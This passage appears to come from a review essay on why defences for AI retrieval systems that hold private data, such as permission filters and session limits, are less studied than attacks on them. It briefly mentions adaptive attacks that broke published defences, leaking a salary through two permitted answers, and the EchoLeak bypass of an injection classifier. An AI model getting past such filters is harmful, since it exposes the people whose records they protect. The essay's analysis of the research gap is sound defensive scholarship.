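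This could hold back defences that watch a whole session. To test a limit of 200 different patient records a week, for example, a researcher needs to know how often honest doctors would exceed it, and she can't learn that from a list of unrelated questions from Google searches. A researcher testing an attack only has to show how many records she recovered. That would explain why researchers produced 31 broad attacks without waiting for a standard benchmark. But it may also be that few people built such benchmarks because there were so few defences to test.

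Yao and colleagues had to build their own dataset to test access across roles. Their other three datasets have no roles. None of the 15 evaluation studies, as Xu and colleagues describe them, is mainly about whether staff in one role can reach another role's documents. Realistic data is probably scarce because hospitals can't simply publish their personnel files and case notes, but nobody has shown that this scarcity caused the shortage of research.

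A less worrying explanation for the small number of papers on permissions is that looking up a user's rights in a database is familiar engineering, which gives academics little new to publish. Mu and colleagues describe a design for Salesforce's business software that combines roles with restrictions on individual fields. Practice may be ahead of the literature, in which case two papers out of 56 would be a poor guide to how many companies use permission filters.

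Nouyep and colleagues suggest that researchers may give less attention to attacks on a system's output than to poisoning because they see them as less novel or damaging. They also suggest that the gap may instead reflect limits in their own collection of papers. The high ratio of attacks to defences in many areas of AI security is consistent with a preference for publishing attacks, but also with defences being harder to build, and a count of papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

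**The move to agents.** Yao and colleagues plan to extend ControlNet to networks of agents. Mu and colleagues expect security research to turn from the content of answers to what agents do, such as changing databases or running code. Interest is therefore shifting, but this is a weak explanation for a gap that Yao and colleagues had already described in April 2025. The shift may matter more from now on. If researchers study only the actions of agents, the case of the accountant who works out a nurse's salary from two permitted answers could get even less attention, because it involves no forbidden use of a tool.

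**Discouragement.** The publication record suggests that researchers did not give up on filters after Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences they tried. At least seven of the survey's 56 defences, including SD-RAG and SEAL-Tag, first appeared in the first four months of 2026, after those results were public. Xu and colleagues found that few defences were tested against an attacker who knew about them, which suggests that most defence researchers underestimated adaptive attacks rather than being discouraged by them.

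Secrecy could help explain the research gap, since companies that sell filters may keep their designs and error rates private, leaving academics little to study. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Mu and colleagues offer this explanation, and outsiders can test a closed filter through its ordinary interface, as Aim Labs did when it got past Microsoft's injection classifier in EchoLeak. Secrecy may still prevent outsiders from learning how often the filter blocks honest users, since only the company and its customers see that traffic.
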